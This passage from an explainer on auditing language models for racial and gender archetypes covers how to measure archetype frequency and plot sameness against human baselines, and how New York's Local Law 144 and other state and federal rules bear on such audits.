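For Black women this gives (0.2475 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.15, the correct rate. The correction is only as precise as the exam. If people have labelled 400 stories about Black women and 60 contain the archetype, the estimate of sensitivity could be off by about plus or minus 10 points. A quick extra check is to change only the race in a story and see whether the judge's answer changes, though for the Mammy a change is sometimes correct.

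### Step 7: Measure frequency, variety and interaction against human writing

The main result is how often each archetype appears in each group's texts, with a margin of error. A toxicity score can't measure this because it rates one text at a time. The auditor should publish the figures for all four groups along with the interaction.

Frequency alone can hide sameness. Each persona in Alexander and colleagues' study had its own name, background and preferences, yet in 48.6 per cent of the cases, all 20 personas in at least one group made the same choice. For stories, a simple measure of sameness is the chance that two of them, picked at random, have the same type of plot:

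$$S=\sum_k q_k^2$$

where *q*ₖ is the share of stories with plot *k*. If 70 per cent of stories about Black women are about overcoming adversity and three other plots have 10 per cent each, *S* is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52. If the four plots are equally common among stories about White women, *S* is 0.25. Unlike a similarity score from embeddings, this measure comes with a list of plots, so a reader can see what the stories have in common.

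Whether a difference is a distortion depends on what people would have written. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, the models found the theme of faith more often in the stories of Black interviewees. This may reflect the interviewees themselves rather than a stereotype, since 71 per cent of the Black participants called themselves very spiritual, compared with 26 per cent of the White participants. Resilience was among the most common themes overall, along with family and personal growth, so finding it in a Black woman's summary does not show that the model treated her differently.

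The best human baseline depends on the task. For summaries, it is the original interview. For reference letters, it could be letters that experienced managers write from the same facts. A baseline for stories is harder to choose because published fiction also contains the archetypes, so a model that matched it exactly would repeat them. New stories that Black women write from the same prompts would be a better comparison, and would also show how often the writers choose strength as a theme when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

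### Who requires such audits, and who resists them

New York City requires a much narrower audit. Under its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools every year. They must also publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of White men, the highest rate, and 18 per cent of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.6.

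The city does at least require auditors to assess Black women as a group. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains that they must calculate ratios for combinations of race and sex, the comparison that the court in *DeGraffenreid* refused to make. But they may leave out any category with less than 2 per cent of the data. If 15 of 1,000 applicants are Black women, the auditor could leave out their result.

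The law also doesn't require auditors to check what a tool writes. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits measure only disparate impact, meaning unequal outcomes from a practice that looks neutral. They would not reveal that a tool calls every Black woman resilient in its notes. Many writing tools probably fall outside the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule human judgement. If a manager reads a chatbot's summary of a candidate among several other documents, the law would not cover the chatbot.

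Enforcement was weak for the first two years. In December 2025, the state comptroller called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

By late 2026 the city was getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to the law firm's clients, says the department has more money, more staff and a new research division, and tells companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In Local Law 25 of 2026, the council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. Neither the stricter approach nor the study extends the required audits to stereotypes in generated text.

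Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes different rules in other states. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if the effect is unintended. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, doesn't require bias audits, but employers have some reason to test voluntarily because courts there may consider anti-bias testing when they decide discrimination claims.

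The federal government moved in the opposite direction in July 2025, when President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that told agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The practices it objected to included manipulating how models represent race and sex, and building in concepts such as unconscious bias and intersectionality. The order did not forbid anyone to test a model, but a company that hopes to sell to the government may hesitate to publish an audit with "intersectional" in the title, or to change how its model portrays Black women.

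The administration has also attacked the idea of disparate impact. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces equal employment law, argues that disparate impact is one of the few existing protections against unfair hiring software. The Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states insist in joint guidance that it remains the law, because a president can't rewrite an act of Congress by executive order.

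The audit doesn't depend on which side of that argument is right. The auditor gives a model the same task for people of different races and genders and checks whether the answers differ, which is also a reasonable test of neutrality.
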